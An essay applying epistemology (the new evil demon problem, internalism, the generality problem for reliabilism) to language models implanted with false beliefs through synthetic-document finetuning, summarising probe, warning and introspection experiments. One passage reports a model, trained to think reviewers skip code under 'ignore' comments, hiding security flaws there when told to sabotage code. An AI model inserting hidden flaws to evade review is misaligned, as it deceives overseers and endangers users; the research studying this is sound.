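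Finetuned models also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. When Wang and colleagues trained some of their models further on transcripts of mathematical reasoning, the implanted beliefs did not weaken.

Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of getting a model to think longer or more carefully, and none consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. They used Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before it answers, and tested six claims, two from each grade except events after the cutoff. The four methods were asking for up to 30 steps of thought, requesting increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case they also told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether that knowledge contradicted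 other facts.

The written reasoning suggests why. Once the model had taken a side early on, it changed sides in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did change, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. By reasoning for longer, the model seems to have worked out which claim its existing information favoured, and this was sometimes the implanted one. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training in reasoning gives models little incentive to question deeply held beliefs. They tested reasoning only up to about 1,200 tokens, less than a thousand words, because Qwen3-32B began to repeat itself after that. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about models that can reason productively for far longer.

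### The inverse cube law

The egregious claims produced inconsistent behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when shown full descriptions of the false and correct laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the correct one. Slocum and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their model, which used the inverse cube law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

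Wang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to treat as true the false claim that human reviewers always skip code beneath a comment telling them to ignore it. When instructed to sneak security flaws into its code, the model sometimes hid them beneath such comments, although it nearly always recognised the claim as false when it compared it with the true account. Just stating the claim in the model's instructions had the same effect, so acting on a claim in this way need not involve much belief.

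It is therefore hard to say whether the gravity model believes in the inverse cube law. Belief in the working sense requires a stable disposition, and this model's disposition depends on how someone raises the subject. One could say that it half believes the false law, or that it has kept both laws and uses one or the other depending on the question. Either way, the demon argument applies less well to the model than to Vicki. She has a settled false belief that there are trees in front of her, and we can ask how well justified it is. The model may have no settled belief in the false law, and to the extent that it has one, it also has the means to correct it.

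*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this problem isn't limited to implanted claims. Whether a belief holds up across contexts probably depends mostly on its content, not on where it came from, and researchers have to check for an implanted belief much as they would for any other. This fits the experiments quite well, since the 450°F figure and the inverse cube law were much less secure than invented news about Kansas, even though the same method implanted all of them.

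### What truth probes detect

All of this evidence comes from what models write. A mentalist also has reason to look inside the model, which researchers do with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A common type calculates

*P*(true) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the list of activations at the end of a statement, **w** and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. In effect, the probe looks for a single direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones.

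Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 statements that put things into the right or wrong category. One of the false statements, for example, might describe a company as a plant. None of the statements were related to the implanted claims. After checking that the probes also worked on other simple truths and falsehoods, they applied the probes to the finetuned models. For most claims outside the egregious grade, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Wang and colleagues had found similar results with probes trained on correct and incorrect Spanish translations.

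This is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the probes also classified the false claim as true in the prompted models, which often dropped it under pressure. A probe of this kind may therefore detect what a model is treating as true for the moment, whether or not the model believes it.

The second test was harder to pass. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a new probe on the other 59, using labels that showed which statements were really true, and then tested it on the one left out. They called the probe adversarial because its training included other implanted falsehoods, so it could learn what distinguishes them. They included the implanted truths because the probe could otherwise have come to label as false anything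 the model had recently learned from synthetic documents.

The adversarial probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed every claim about events after the cutoff and identified only two of the five about earlier events. When the researchers removed the implanted truths from the probe's training data, it did better on the earlier events but still missed every claim about later ones.

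The failure on later events is unsurprising. The model had no other information about them, so its weights held no evidence against the false claims except how likely they sounded. No probe could do better across a same-weights pair, because both copies have identical activations and the probe would give the same result for a claim that is true in one world and false in the other. The three missed claims about earlier events are more interesting, since the original training text did contain reports that contradicted them. Perhaps a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B had never learned much about some of these events. One of the claims concerned the collapse of Estonia's coalition government, and another the death of the last speaker of Jedek, a language of the Malay Peninsula.

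Slocum and colleagues warn that even when a probe succeeds, the difference it detects need not mean that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. They examined the features their probe relied on. Some had to do with falsehood, including one that responds to conspiracy theories. Another responds to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. Others respond to how normal or surprising something is. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have learned to detect their style. The model could still believe the claims in that case, just as a person can believe a fact while remembering that it came from a sensationalist magazine.

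A mentalist need not treat every such difference as relevant either. If the 450°F model represents its claim as surprising, that could be relevant to how well the claim fits with the rest of its information. If its activations carry only a trace of the documents' vocabulary, it is hard to see why that should affect justification. A failed probe shows only that one kind of simple classifier, which uses a single direction across many topics, did not distinguish two beliefs, so they may still differ internally.

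The model may also retain the truth in a form that none of these tests detect. Wang and colleagues note that when researchers try to make a model forget something, the information often remains in the weights, and a little further training can bring it back. They suggest a stricter standard, which requires that a model be unable to tell its implanted beliefs from its true ones even after being trained to do so. Most of the implanted falsehoods failed the adversarial probe, which comes close to this standard.

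### Warnings and pretence

Notices that the documents were synthetic weakened only the egregious beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tried several ways to make such warnings more effective. In one version they described a document as a fake from "Makebelievistan", and in another they added a preamble identifying exactly which parts were false. They also trained models on conversations instead of documents, with the warning in either the user's question or the model's reply. In each case, the models believed the more plausible claims about as strongly as before.

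Models given information about the method also held the implanted claims as firmly as other models did. The researchers trained one set on 40,000 paraphrases of the article by Wang and colleagues before implanting anything, and gave another set the article in their instructions.

Having the model pretend during training was the only change that reliably prevented belief. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that began with an instruction listing the false facts, describing them as false, and requiring the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents weakened belief but did not always prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on the conversations changed only how the model behaves when it plays a role. The model could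 already produce the false answers by following the instruction, so its ordinary answers did not have to change.

This result helps to answer the worry about pretence. The false answers persisted after training on ordinary synthetic documents but disappeared after training to pretend. If the documents had only taught the models to play a part, both kinds of training should have had much the same effect.

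When asked how machine-written the documents looked, the original Llama model rated most of them as highly synthetic, but training on them changed its beliefs anyway. The finetuned models rated documents on the topic they had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than genuine web pages. Training had thus changed how the models assessed the source as well as what they believed about the subject, so a model that reread the documents to check its belief would find them more convincing than it should. Whether the ignored signs of fabrication make the belief less justified depends on whether they are part of the model's evidence.

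Citing real institutions did not strengthen the model's belief, which is surprising because earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust text that looks reliable. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote technical language in everyday terms, belief weakened on some tests, especially when the model had to choose between two technical descriptions. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent authority may not have been the cause.

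### Whether a model can tell what was implanted

If a model could identify the implanted claim when asked, it would have some reflective access to the problem with its belief, and an access internalist could take that into account. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what it might be. Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. They seem to have named the subject because training had made it prominent, not because they had detected that the information was false.

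Adding web pages and the tag almost entirely removed this ability. Two other approaches worked better. A second language model that hadn't been given the claim could often help the first one identify it over four turns of conversation. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs also worked, probably because the documents so often presented the claim as surprising.

So a finetuned model may be able to report that its belief about oven temperatures is unusual without being able to tell that the belief is false or came from fabricated documents. Vicki is in a similar position, although her beliefs don't seem unusual to her.

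### Larger and newer models

These studies found no sign that more capable models are harder to deceive. Wang and colleagues implanted egregious claims in Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and belief stayed roughly constant as capability increased. Slocum and colleagues tested open-weight models of between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations. Those models showed especially strong belief, and the largest showed the strongest.

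All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and today's are much more capable. The trend gives some reason to expect that synthetic documents would still work on them, but Wang and colleagues caution that more advanced models might recover the truth through careful introspection, better knowledge of the technique or a more robust picture of the world. A model working as an agent would also keep coming across real information that contradicts the claim. Anyone who wants to use such a model as a sincere but mistaken speaker, for instance to test a lie detector, therefore can't assume that it believes the claim, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out. They have to check this for each model and claim.

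## What evidence a trained model has

After synthetic document finetuning, a model that believes Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS can't consult the 40,000 reports and policy papers that taught it this. It has only its weights and any text in the current conversation. Internalists have to say which of these could support the claim, and how well.

### From the demon to the mind

Feldman and Conee's principle about mental duplicates follows from the broader thesis that the justification of a person's beliefs supervenes on their "occurrent and dispositional" mental states, meaning that it can't differ unless those states do. An occurrent state is active now, like a thought someone is having, while a dispositional state is stored, like your knowledge of a childhood address while you are thinking about lunch. The inclusion of dispositional states matters a great deal for language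 models, because nearly everything a model has learned is stored.

In *The demon that makes us go mental*, Egeland (2018) argues that mentalism best explains the intuition about the demon case. Egeland adds a case with much less deception. Claire collects ancient artefacts and vividly remembers the sellers as honest. Many were swindlers, and a ring she believes is from the Viking Age is a replica. Her belief about the ring seems no less justified than it would be if the sellers had been honest. Claire resembles the Indonesia model more than Vicki does, because she is wrong about only a few things. But the model has no impression of its documents comparable to Claire's memory of the sellers.

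According to Egeland, Ralph Wedgwood argued in 2002 that the intuitions behind the demon problem count against every form of externalism, not only reliabilism. If an externalist replaces reliability with another external condition, such as causal contact with the facts, the demon can remove that too without changing Vicki's mental life, and she seems no less reasonable. Madison points out that Wedgwood's view is about rationality and leaves open whether justification is something different. An externalist could therefore accept Wedgwood's argument and still deny that the deceived copy of a model is as justified as the other.

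Wedgwood also doesn't require thinkers to be aware of what justifies their beliefs. Access internalists do, but they disagree about how much awareness is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes access to one's grounds from access to whether those grounds are good enough. Madison thinks internalists should require thinkers to be aware, or able to become aware, of each thing that contributes to a belief's justification and that it does so.

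Most of this debate concerns propositional justification, which is having good enough reason to believe something, whether or not one believes it for that reason. A belief has doxastic justification only if it is also based on that reason. So we have to ask whether the model has any support for its claim, and whether it believes the claim because of that support.

### Four kinds of support

The most obvious support is the rest of what the model learned, including the background and apparent reasons in the documents. These supporting claims can be quite stable. When Slocum and colleagues asked the model trained on the Fibonacci claim for advice on a finance curriculum, it cited the same brain-imaging studies as in its tuition estimate. Both answers also mentioned a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions had become 23% more accurate.

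The studies and the fund's success are fictional, but on Egeland's view the model's beliefs about them can still be evidence. Claire's false belief that the sellers were honest supports her belief about the ring just as much as a true one would. Philosophers who limit evidence to what a person knows would disagree.

However, a model can produce supporting details that it never stored. Goldman described a train passenger who has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes, so he could easily get evidence about the landscape but doesn't have it yet. Feldman and Conee agree, and distinguish evidence already in memory from the potential to acquire some. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, which generates remembered and invented details in the same way. In its tuition estimate, the Fibonacci model also gave an average enrolment of 68 students, which it probably made up on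 the spot. A detail that recurs across conversations is more likely to be stored. An invented reason can't have supported the belief before the model invented it.

Stored claims need support of their own. Coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by fitting together, could accept the Fibonacci model's network of claims, provided it also fits what the model already believed about finance. Foundationalists, who think that justification has to start from beliefs that don't depend on other beliefs, would ask why the model should believe in the brain-imaging studies. One answer might be that the model seems to remember them.

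People who recall a fact often have a sense of having learned it. Feldman and Conee allow that the vividness of a recollection, and the accompanying confidence, could justify a belief. A model might have a counterpart, such as an internal state that marks a claim as known. Truth probes may detect something like this. But they also classified claims as true when researchers had only put them in a model's instructions, so what they detect isn't specific to memory.

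A mentalist also has to distinguish the felt attractiveness of a claim from belief in it. Alvin Plantinga objected that if this attractiveness is evidence, then people have evidence for everything they believe. Feldman and Conee replied that some beliefs don't feel attractive, such as those people reluctantly accept because of an argument, and that a bare impulse to believe would often be too little evidence anyway. The same problem arises for models. If the high probability a model assigns to 450°F were its evidence for 450°F, then training a model repeatedly on any sentence would justify it in believing that sentence.

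The closest thing most language models have to current perception is the context window, which holds the text a model can take into account as it answers. Suppose it contains a search result reporting Indonesia's withdrawal. A mentalist can count the model's representation of the report as evidence, but not the report itself. An access internalist can usually count the representation too, because the model can quote the report and explain why it matters. On both views, a convincing forgery can justify a model in believing something false, just as it can justify a person.

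Written reasoning is even easier to access, but the reasons a model writes down may not be the reasons it believes the claim. According to *Defending Internalism* (2025), a Harvard epistemology course handout, evidentialists think a belief is well-founded only if the thinker bases it on evidence that supports it, and the belief would still be supported if any of the thinker's other evidence were added. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the model rarely changed sides once it had taken one. Much of its later reasoning may therefore have defended the answer instead of producing it. Such reasoning can show that a model has support for its belief, but not that it bases the belief on that support.

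An access internalist also needs to know when a model's reports about itself are genuine. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and checked how this affected its reports about its internal states. The paper concludes that modern models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. It also warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion, because training data include examples of introspection and a model may make up claims about its own states.

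A model's statement that it remembers reading about Indonesia's withdrawal is weak evidence that it has access to any such memory. An access internalist should count an internal state as evidence only if the model's reports depend on it. This would include stored details that the model can reliably state, but exclude states that affect its answers without affecting its reports. Madison's requirement would exclude more, because the model would also have to appreciate how each detail supports the claim. Feldman and Conee reject such requirements, arguing that few people would have justified beliefs if they had to know what justifies what.

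### Forgotten evidence

A model no longer has the text it learned from in pretraining, except for passages it has memorised. This applies to the true things it learned as well as the false ones. If a belief stopped being justified once the original evidence for it was lost, almost none of a model's beliefs would be justified.

People lose their original evidence too. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people seldom keep track of their reasons for a belief, and Goldman turned this into an objection to internalism in "Internalism Exposed" (1999). In Goldman's example, Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for health, and she still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Her belief seems justified, even though her original evidence is no longer in her mind.

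Feldman and Conee reply that Sally has other evidence. She may recall the fact vividly, she has probably heard many times that vegetables are healthy, and she knows her memory is generally accurate. They doubt her belief would be justified if she had no background information of this kind and no reason to trust her memory.

Goldman then changed the case so that Sally learned about broccoli from the *National Inquirer*, which he assumed to be unreliable, and has again forgotten the source. Her present state of mind is the same as before, yet Goldman denied that her belief is justified. Feldman and Conee think it is justified but isn't knowledge, because it is true only by luck, as in Gettier's cases.

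They admit that this may seem odd. Sally's belief was unjustified when she formed it, because she had reason to distrust the source, yet forgetting the source seems to have made it justified. They answer that she has lost a defeater. If she knows that she is usually careful about her sources, then whatever she still remembers has some support, and nothing she is now aware of counts against this belief. They then suppose that she also believes that peas are healthy, which she learned from the *New York Times*, and that she has forgotten both sources. From her current perspective, it would be completely unreasonable to give up one belief and keep the other.

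This argument carries over to models fairly well. Suppose a model has learned about one event from genuine news reports and about another from fabricated ones. The two events are equally plausible, and the model retains no information about either source. It has no reason to drop one belief and keep the other, so a mentalist who agrees with Feldman and Conee should say that both are justified or that neither is. The false belief can be as justified as the true one, though it isn't a Gettier case, because Gettier cases involve true beliefs.

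The comparison is weakest on Sally's reasons to trust her memory. She chose what to read with some care and has often found that she remembered correctly. A model doesn't choose its training text, and though it may have learned that models like it are usually right about well-documented subjects, it may also have learned that they make things up and that developers can change what they believe. So it has less reason to trust an isolated memory of a diplomatic event than Sally has to trust her memory about broccoli. Both copies in a same-weights pair are in this position, so they remain equally justified, but perhaps not very highly.

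### Present states and past ones

Someone who thinks that Sally's source still matters doesn't have to become a reliabilist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that internalism is typically a "time-slice view", on which only a thinker's internal condition at the time counts. But an internalist could also count past mental states, including Sally's original distrust of the *Inquirer*. Moon, in *The New Evil Demon, a Frankfurt-style Counterfactual Intervener, and a Subject’s Perspective*, divides internalists into three groups, where internal states are non-factive mental states:

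- Strong internalists think that justification depends only on conscious internal states.
- Moderate internalists think that some unconscious internal states, such as stored beliefs, also matter.
- Historical internalists think that some past internal states also matter.

Strong and moderate internalists can disagree about what justification a model has once its training documents are gone. Taken literally, strong internalism implies that a model has no justification unless it is conscious. One could replace conscious states with active ones, meaning whatever the model is representing as it answers. But its justification would then depend heavily on how much it happened to write, since fewer of its supporting claims might be active during a one-word answer than during a page of reasons. Moderate internalism avoids this by counting stored claims whether or not the model mentions them.

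In *Three Forms of Internalism and the New Evil Demon Problem* (2012), Moon argues that moderate and historical internalists face their own demon problem. His argument has the same form as Lehrer and Cohen's argument against reliabilism. In both, we remove the factor that the theory relies on, keep everything that the thinker is conscious of, and ask whether justification has changed. Moon's character Augustine* shares all of Augustine's conscious states throughout his seventy-six years but has no unconscious ones. Their conscious beliefs seem equally justified, which suggests that unconscious states are irrelevant to their justification.

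Kevin McCain, a moderate internalist, replied that Augustine* is impossible because conscious beliefs require certain dispositions and concepts, which in turn require unconscious states. Moon grants this for the sake of argument and introduces Augustine**, for whom a demon deletes every unconscious state except those his conscious states require. The deleted states include most of those that moderate internalists care about, such as the premises from which he once inferred a belief and any defeaters he isn't thinking about. Moon judges Augustine** to be just as justified as the original Augustine.

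McCain and Moon also disagree about a smaller case:

1. Fred has been working outside all day. He looks at the horizon and believes that he is seeing a beautiful sunset. He also has the stored belief that it is evening.
2. Another person has just woken up and has no idea how long she has slept. She has the same visual experience and forms the same belief about a sunset. Her belief seems unjustified, presumably because it could just as well be dawn.
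3. Melissa is exactly like Fred, except that a demon deletes her stored belief that it is evening, keeps her belief about the sunset in place, and restores everything three seconds later. She notices nothing.

Moon's intuition is that Melissa's belief remains justified during the three seconds. McCain thinks she has lost an essential part of her evidence and is temporarily no better off than the person who has just woken up. Moon replies that other internalists can resist this. A historical internalist can point out that Melissa, unlike that person, once consciously believed that it was evening. A strong internalist can say that all three are equally justified because their conscious states are the same.

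Moon also questions McCain's reason for counting stored states, which is that the thinker could bring them to mind by reflecting. Suppose the demon leaves Melissa's stored belief alone but is ready to distract her if she starts to reflect. She never does, so the demon never acts. The stored belief is now inaccessible to her, but it's hard to see how a plan the demon never carries out could make her less justified. Access internalists would face the same difficulty with a filter that would have stopped a model from mentioning some fact but was never triggered.

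Moon finds none of these positions satisfactory. Strong internalism implies that the person who has just woken up is justified, and moderate internalism implies that Melissa isn't. Historical internalism gives the intuitive verdict on all three people, but Moon thinks it also has a demon problem. Moon expects the disagreement with McCain to remain a standoff without further argument. Poudineh's *The New Evil Demon Problem for Internalists* defends the internalists and argues that Moon's argument fails.

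Engineers could in principle do to a model roughly what the demon does to Augustine**. They could stop it halfway through an answer about Indonesia, keep its current activations, and alter its weights to remove the stored reasons for the withdrawal. A moderate internalist would say that the model has become less justified, while a strong internalist would say that nothing relevant has changed. To persuade readers that Augustine** is still justified, Moon points out that they could be in his position themselves. This is less helpful with a model, because it's unclear whether things seem any way to it. Moon's cases are therefore weaker objections to moderate internalism about models than about people, and moderate internalism seems the most workable present-state view of a model.

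### Ignored warnings

Models trained on documents labeled as false still believed the more plausible claims in them. Vicki, the demon's victim, differs from these models because her experience contains no hint of the vat for her to ignore.

For a present-state internalist, the warned model's justification depends on whether it still retains the warning. If the model has lost it completely, it is like Sally after she forgets that her source was the *Inquirer*. The defeater is gone, and the model is as justified as one that learned the same things from documents without warnings. A historical internalist can say instead that the belief was never justified, because the warning was there when it formed, and that losing the warning later doesn't make it justified.

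The model might also retain the warning but fail to use it. In Moon's example, Dainis sees some widgets that look red and believes they are red. The factory foreman recently told him that red lights are shining on all the widgets, but Dainis isn't thinking about this. Many moderate internalists would say his stored knowledge defeats his belief. A strong internalist would have to disagree, because the knowledge is unconscious.

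To find out what remains of the warnings, researchers could ask warned models whether they have come across any suggestion that the reports of Indonesia's withdrawal were fabricated, and compare their answers with those of models trained on the same documents without warnings. If the warned models mentioned fabrication more often, some of the warning would have survived, and a moderate internalist should count it against the belief.

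If no trace of the warnings survived training, judging the model only by its present state has an uncomfortable result. A training method that erased every warning would leave a model with better-justified beliefs than one that preserved them. Feldman and Conee could reply, as they do about Sally, that a fault in how someone acquired a belief needn't be a fault in holding it now. This seems right about what the model should do next, since without any trace of the warning it has no more reason to drop this belief than any other equally plausible one. But the reply leaves out the lost warning, which matters when we assess how the model got into this state, and which historical internalism takes into account.

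The historical verdict also has a difficulty, because it has to treat the warning as evidence the model once had. The model did process the warning during training, and if text in the context window is evidence when a model answers a question, text processed in training should be evidence too. But training changes a model's weights whether or not the model represents the text as false. The model doesn't read a document and then decide whether to accept it. It therefore didn't dismiss the warning as a stubborn reader would, and its belief may have been badly formed without any bad reasoning on its part.

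A warning in the current conversation raises fewer problems. When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been finetuned on something false, the warning was in the context window, so present-state and historical internalists should both count it as evidence. But it didn't identify the false claim. Someone who learns that one of their thousands of beliefs is false should become only slightly less confident in each, unless they have reason to suspect one in particular. The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity has excellent reason to suspect that law, but the Indonesia model has little reason to suspect its belief about BRICS, so keeping that belief may be fairly reasonable.

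Since the gravity model still has the correct law, its total stored evidence counts strongly against the false one, and its belief in the false law is unjustified on any present-state view that includes stored claims. An access internalist can agree, because the model can detect the conflict. A historical internalist can also count all the physics in the model's original training text, which the fabricated documents do little to outweigh. Only a strong internalist might excuse the model, and only during a calculation in which the false law is active and the correct one isn't. But forgetting the correct law during an exam question wouldn't justify a physics student in using a false one, so this looks like a reason to doubt strong internalism.

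Nothing the Indonesia model has learned contradicts its claim, so if the documents had no warnings, present-state and historical internalists can both say the claim is justified to some degree. They are more likely to disagree over false claims about earlier events, such as the one about Estonia's coalition government. If the model retains nothing from the genuine reports in its original training text, only a historical internalist can count those reports against the belief.

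### Whether models have any internalist justification

These verdicts would matter little if no model met the internalists' conditions. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that none does. Hila combines mentalism with access internalism, so evidence consists of mental states, but thinkers must also have access to those states and be able to give reasons as premises for what they believe. Hila calls this kind of justification reflective. Someone who understands the proof that transfinite numbers exist has it, while someone who merely trusts mathematicians does not.

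According to Hila, language models lack internalist justification because they have no access to the reasons their information is well-founded, and "do not know why they know". They only pass on, more or less reliably, what people have already worked out. If so, the two copies in a same-weights pair have equal internalist justification only because neither has any.

Hila's conclusion depends on the requirement that a believer have access to what justifies its beliefs. Hila accepts that models have robust internal representations of their training data. If some of these are mental states, a mentalist who doesn't require access could say that they justify a model's beliefs, even if the model can't explain how. The objection is therefore much stronger against access internalism about models than against mentalism.

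The standard may also rule out too many of people's beliefs. By this standard, Sally has no reflective justification for her belief about broccoli, and most commuters have none for believing that a bridge is safe. Hila accepts that people can reflectively justify only a fraction of what they believe and have to rely on others for the rest, but says they have a duty to evaluate how reliable those sources are. For Hila, the important difference is that people can check their sources and models can't. Hila's evidence is that people control what models learn from, and that models can't evaluate evidence and persistently make things up.

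The evidence for Hila's objection is weaker than it was in 2024. A model that writes out a proof, finds a faulty step and corrects it does at least part of what Hila requires of a mathematician. The introspection experiments suggest that models have some access to their own states, though Hila could reasonably reply that noticing an inserted concept falls far short of knowing why a belief is well-founded. The objection remains strong for implanted news. The Indonesia model can repeat the reasons in its brief, but it can't tell where they came from or whether the source was reliable.

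*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) criticises a different account of language models for relying on internalist standards. It argues that human knowledge has always depended on testimony, instruments, archives and communities that correct mistakes, rather than coming from isolated minds. So a model's lack of belief doesn't by itself settle the epistemic status of the practice of using it. This is a good reason not to dismiss everything people learn from using models. But the argument is about the practice, not the model, so it doesn't show that a comparison between two models' beliefs has any content.

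Cohen's comparison between careful and careless reasoners is more useful for that purpose. Suppose two models are trained on the same false documents with the same warnings, but only one becomes less confident in the claims and can explain that their source was suspect. That model seems to have handled its evidence better. If this is a difference in justification, then models can be more or less justified, and it is meaningful to say that two of them are equally justified. Hila could reply that the models differ only in how they process information, but would then have to explain why the same difference between two people would be a difference in justification.

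If Hila is right, the demon argument is no objection to reliabilism about language models, because the deceived copy has no internalist justification that reliabilism fails to explain. Hila thinks that models can meet a reliabilist standard, but that their output is only as good as their training data. A model trained on accurate text could then have reliabilist justification, while one trained mostly on falsehoods would have neither reliabilist nor internalist justification. If only a few of the documents are false, as with the Indonesia model, whether the model has reliabilist justification would depend on which process has to be reliable.

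## Which process has to be reliable

Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 990 right. The other ten answers are falsehoods that researchers implanted by training it on fabricated documents, including the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS. Process reliabilism doesn't determine whether the model's belief about Indonesia is justified until we specify which process produced it. If the process is answering factual questions, it yields truths 99% of the time, and the Indonesia belief is justified, like the 990 true ones. If the process is learning from fabricated documents, all ten beliefs it produced are false, and the Indonesia belief is not justified.

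If 40 of the questions are about recent diplomacy, including the ten about implanted claims, a reliabilist could also take a middle option and count only those 40.

| Process | Answers counted | True answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| Answering questions about recent diplomacy | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Learning from fabricated documents | 10 | 0 | 0% |

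Goldman doesn't require perfect reliability, but he sets no exact threshold, so 75% may or may not be enough. Yet every row describes the same belief with the same history.

### The generality problem

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and Conee and Feldman developed it into a full objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple near the house. The particular sequence of events that produces her belief, from light entering her eyes to neurons firing, happens only once, so it can't be right most of the time. Only a repeatable type of process can be reliable, and the sequence belongs to countless types. It is a case of vision, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying the species of a tree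 behind a solid obstruction, in this case a transparent window. Since these types differ widely in reliability, Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete" without a rule for choosing among them.

They set three conditions on such a rule:

- It must be principled, and not just pick whichever type gives the intuitive verdict in each case.
- Its verdicts must be defensible, so that the reliability of the chosen types roughly matches how justified the beliefs are.
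- It must be reliabilist in spirit. A rule that recognised only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, would be a theory of evidence under another name.

The first condition is easy to break when discussing language models. Someone who already thinks the Indonesia belief is unjustified will naturally say it came from fabricated documents, while someone who thinks it is justified will say it was learned from text. Conee and Feldman compare choosing a description this way to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding which horses are suitable by looking at the results.

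Defining "fabricated documents" as documents whose central claim is false is also a problem, because learning that claim from them then produces false beliefs by definition. Every false belief belongs to some type defined this way, so if we judged reliability by such types, no false belief could ever be justified. A fairer definition would be documents written to a brief that researchers chose without regard to its truth. The reliability of learning from those documents depends on what share of the briefs' claims are true. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 truths and 20 falsehoods in one model, so the reliability would be 50% in that case, assuming the model came to believe them all.

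### Attempts to pick out one type

Everyday categories of process are too broad. Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not that it has a particular number of leaves. "Learning from text" is also too broad, because it covers both learning about a capital city from thousands of mentions and learning a detail from a single badly scanned page.

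Scientific categories are more precise, but there are also many of them. A computer scientist could accurately say that the Indonesia belief came from next-word prediction, from finetuning on synthetic documents, or from the strengthening of an association between two names. Conee and Feldman illustrate this with a pot of water boiling at sea level. The event is a case of boiling water at that pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid, and none of these is the one real type.

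Another approach chooses the narrowest type, which includes only sequences with exactly the same causally relevant features. This gives a unique answer, but each type then leads to only one belief, and any process that leads to a necessary truth is perfectly reliable, even if it is a guess. Conee and Feldman also imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have that many notches, Jones's process is as reliable as an expert's. For the same-weights pair, the narrowest type leads only to the belief that Indonesia withdrew. That type is perfectly reliable in the world where Indonesia withdrew and perfectly unreliable in the other, so there is little difference between a justified belief and a true one.

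Conee and Feldman also consider a proposal based on the work of Mark Heller, who thinks that context determines which type is relevant. If Jones says that he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key, we know what type of process he means when he later calls the one he used reliable. This might work in a laboratory where researchers compare claims learned from web pages with claims learned from synthetic documents, because they have already named the types. But in most conversations nobody has listed the types, and a speaker can be wrong about where a belief came from. Someone may dismiss Smith's identification of a bird because she only glimpsed it, when she actually recognised its song. Similarly, a user who assumes that the model learned about Indonesia from ordinary news is thinking of a process that never took place.

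Goldman tentatively suggested that the relevant processes are content-neutral, meaning they accept inputs about anything. He wanted to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but would not seem to justify anyone's beliefs. The restriction would exclude "believing reports about Indonesia" but not "learning from documents written to a chosen brief", since a brief can be about any subject, so it rules out neither the 99% nor the 0%.

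Conee and Feldman judge the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak", but a later overview on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, leaves open whether any proposed solution is satisfactory. The philosopher Michael Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because it arises whenever someone defends a belief by citing the reliability of its source. For example, a user who trusts the model's answer about Indonesia because of its 99% record has to explain why the 75% record on diplomacy is not the relevant one.

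Conee (2013) disputes Bishop's argument in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Bishop seems right that anyone who relies on track records has to choose one. But a mentalist can say what makes the model's belief justified without mentioning a track record, and a process reliabilist can't, so the problem is still worse for reliabilism.

### Training considered apart from its text

A reliabilist could also avoid counting either answers or documents, and assess the training method separately from the text it receives. Goldman's conditional reliability, which he applied to memory as well as reasoning, offers a way to do this. As a fraction, it is

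(true beliefs formed from true inputs) ÷ (all beliefs formed from true inputs).

Suppose for simplicity that the model learned its 990 true answers from accurate text and its ten false ones from false text. Only the 990 answers learned from accurate text count, and all of them are true, so training is 100% conditionally reliable. Now suppose a second model learned 900 of its 1,000 answers from false text and 100 from accurate text, and repeats all of it faithfully. Only 10% of its answers are true, but its training is also 100% conditionally reliable, because the measure doesn't depend on how much of the corpus is false.

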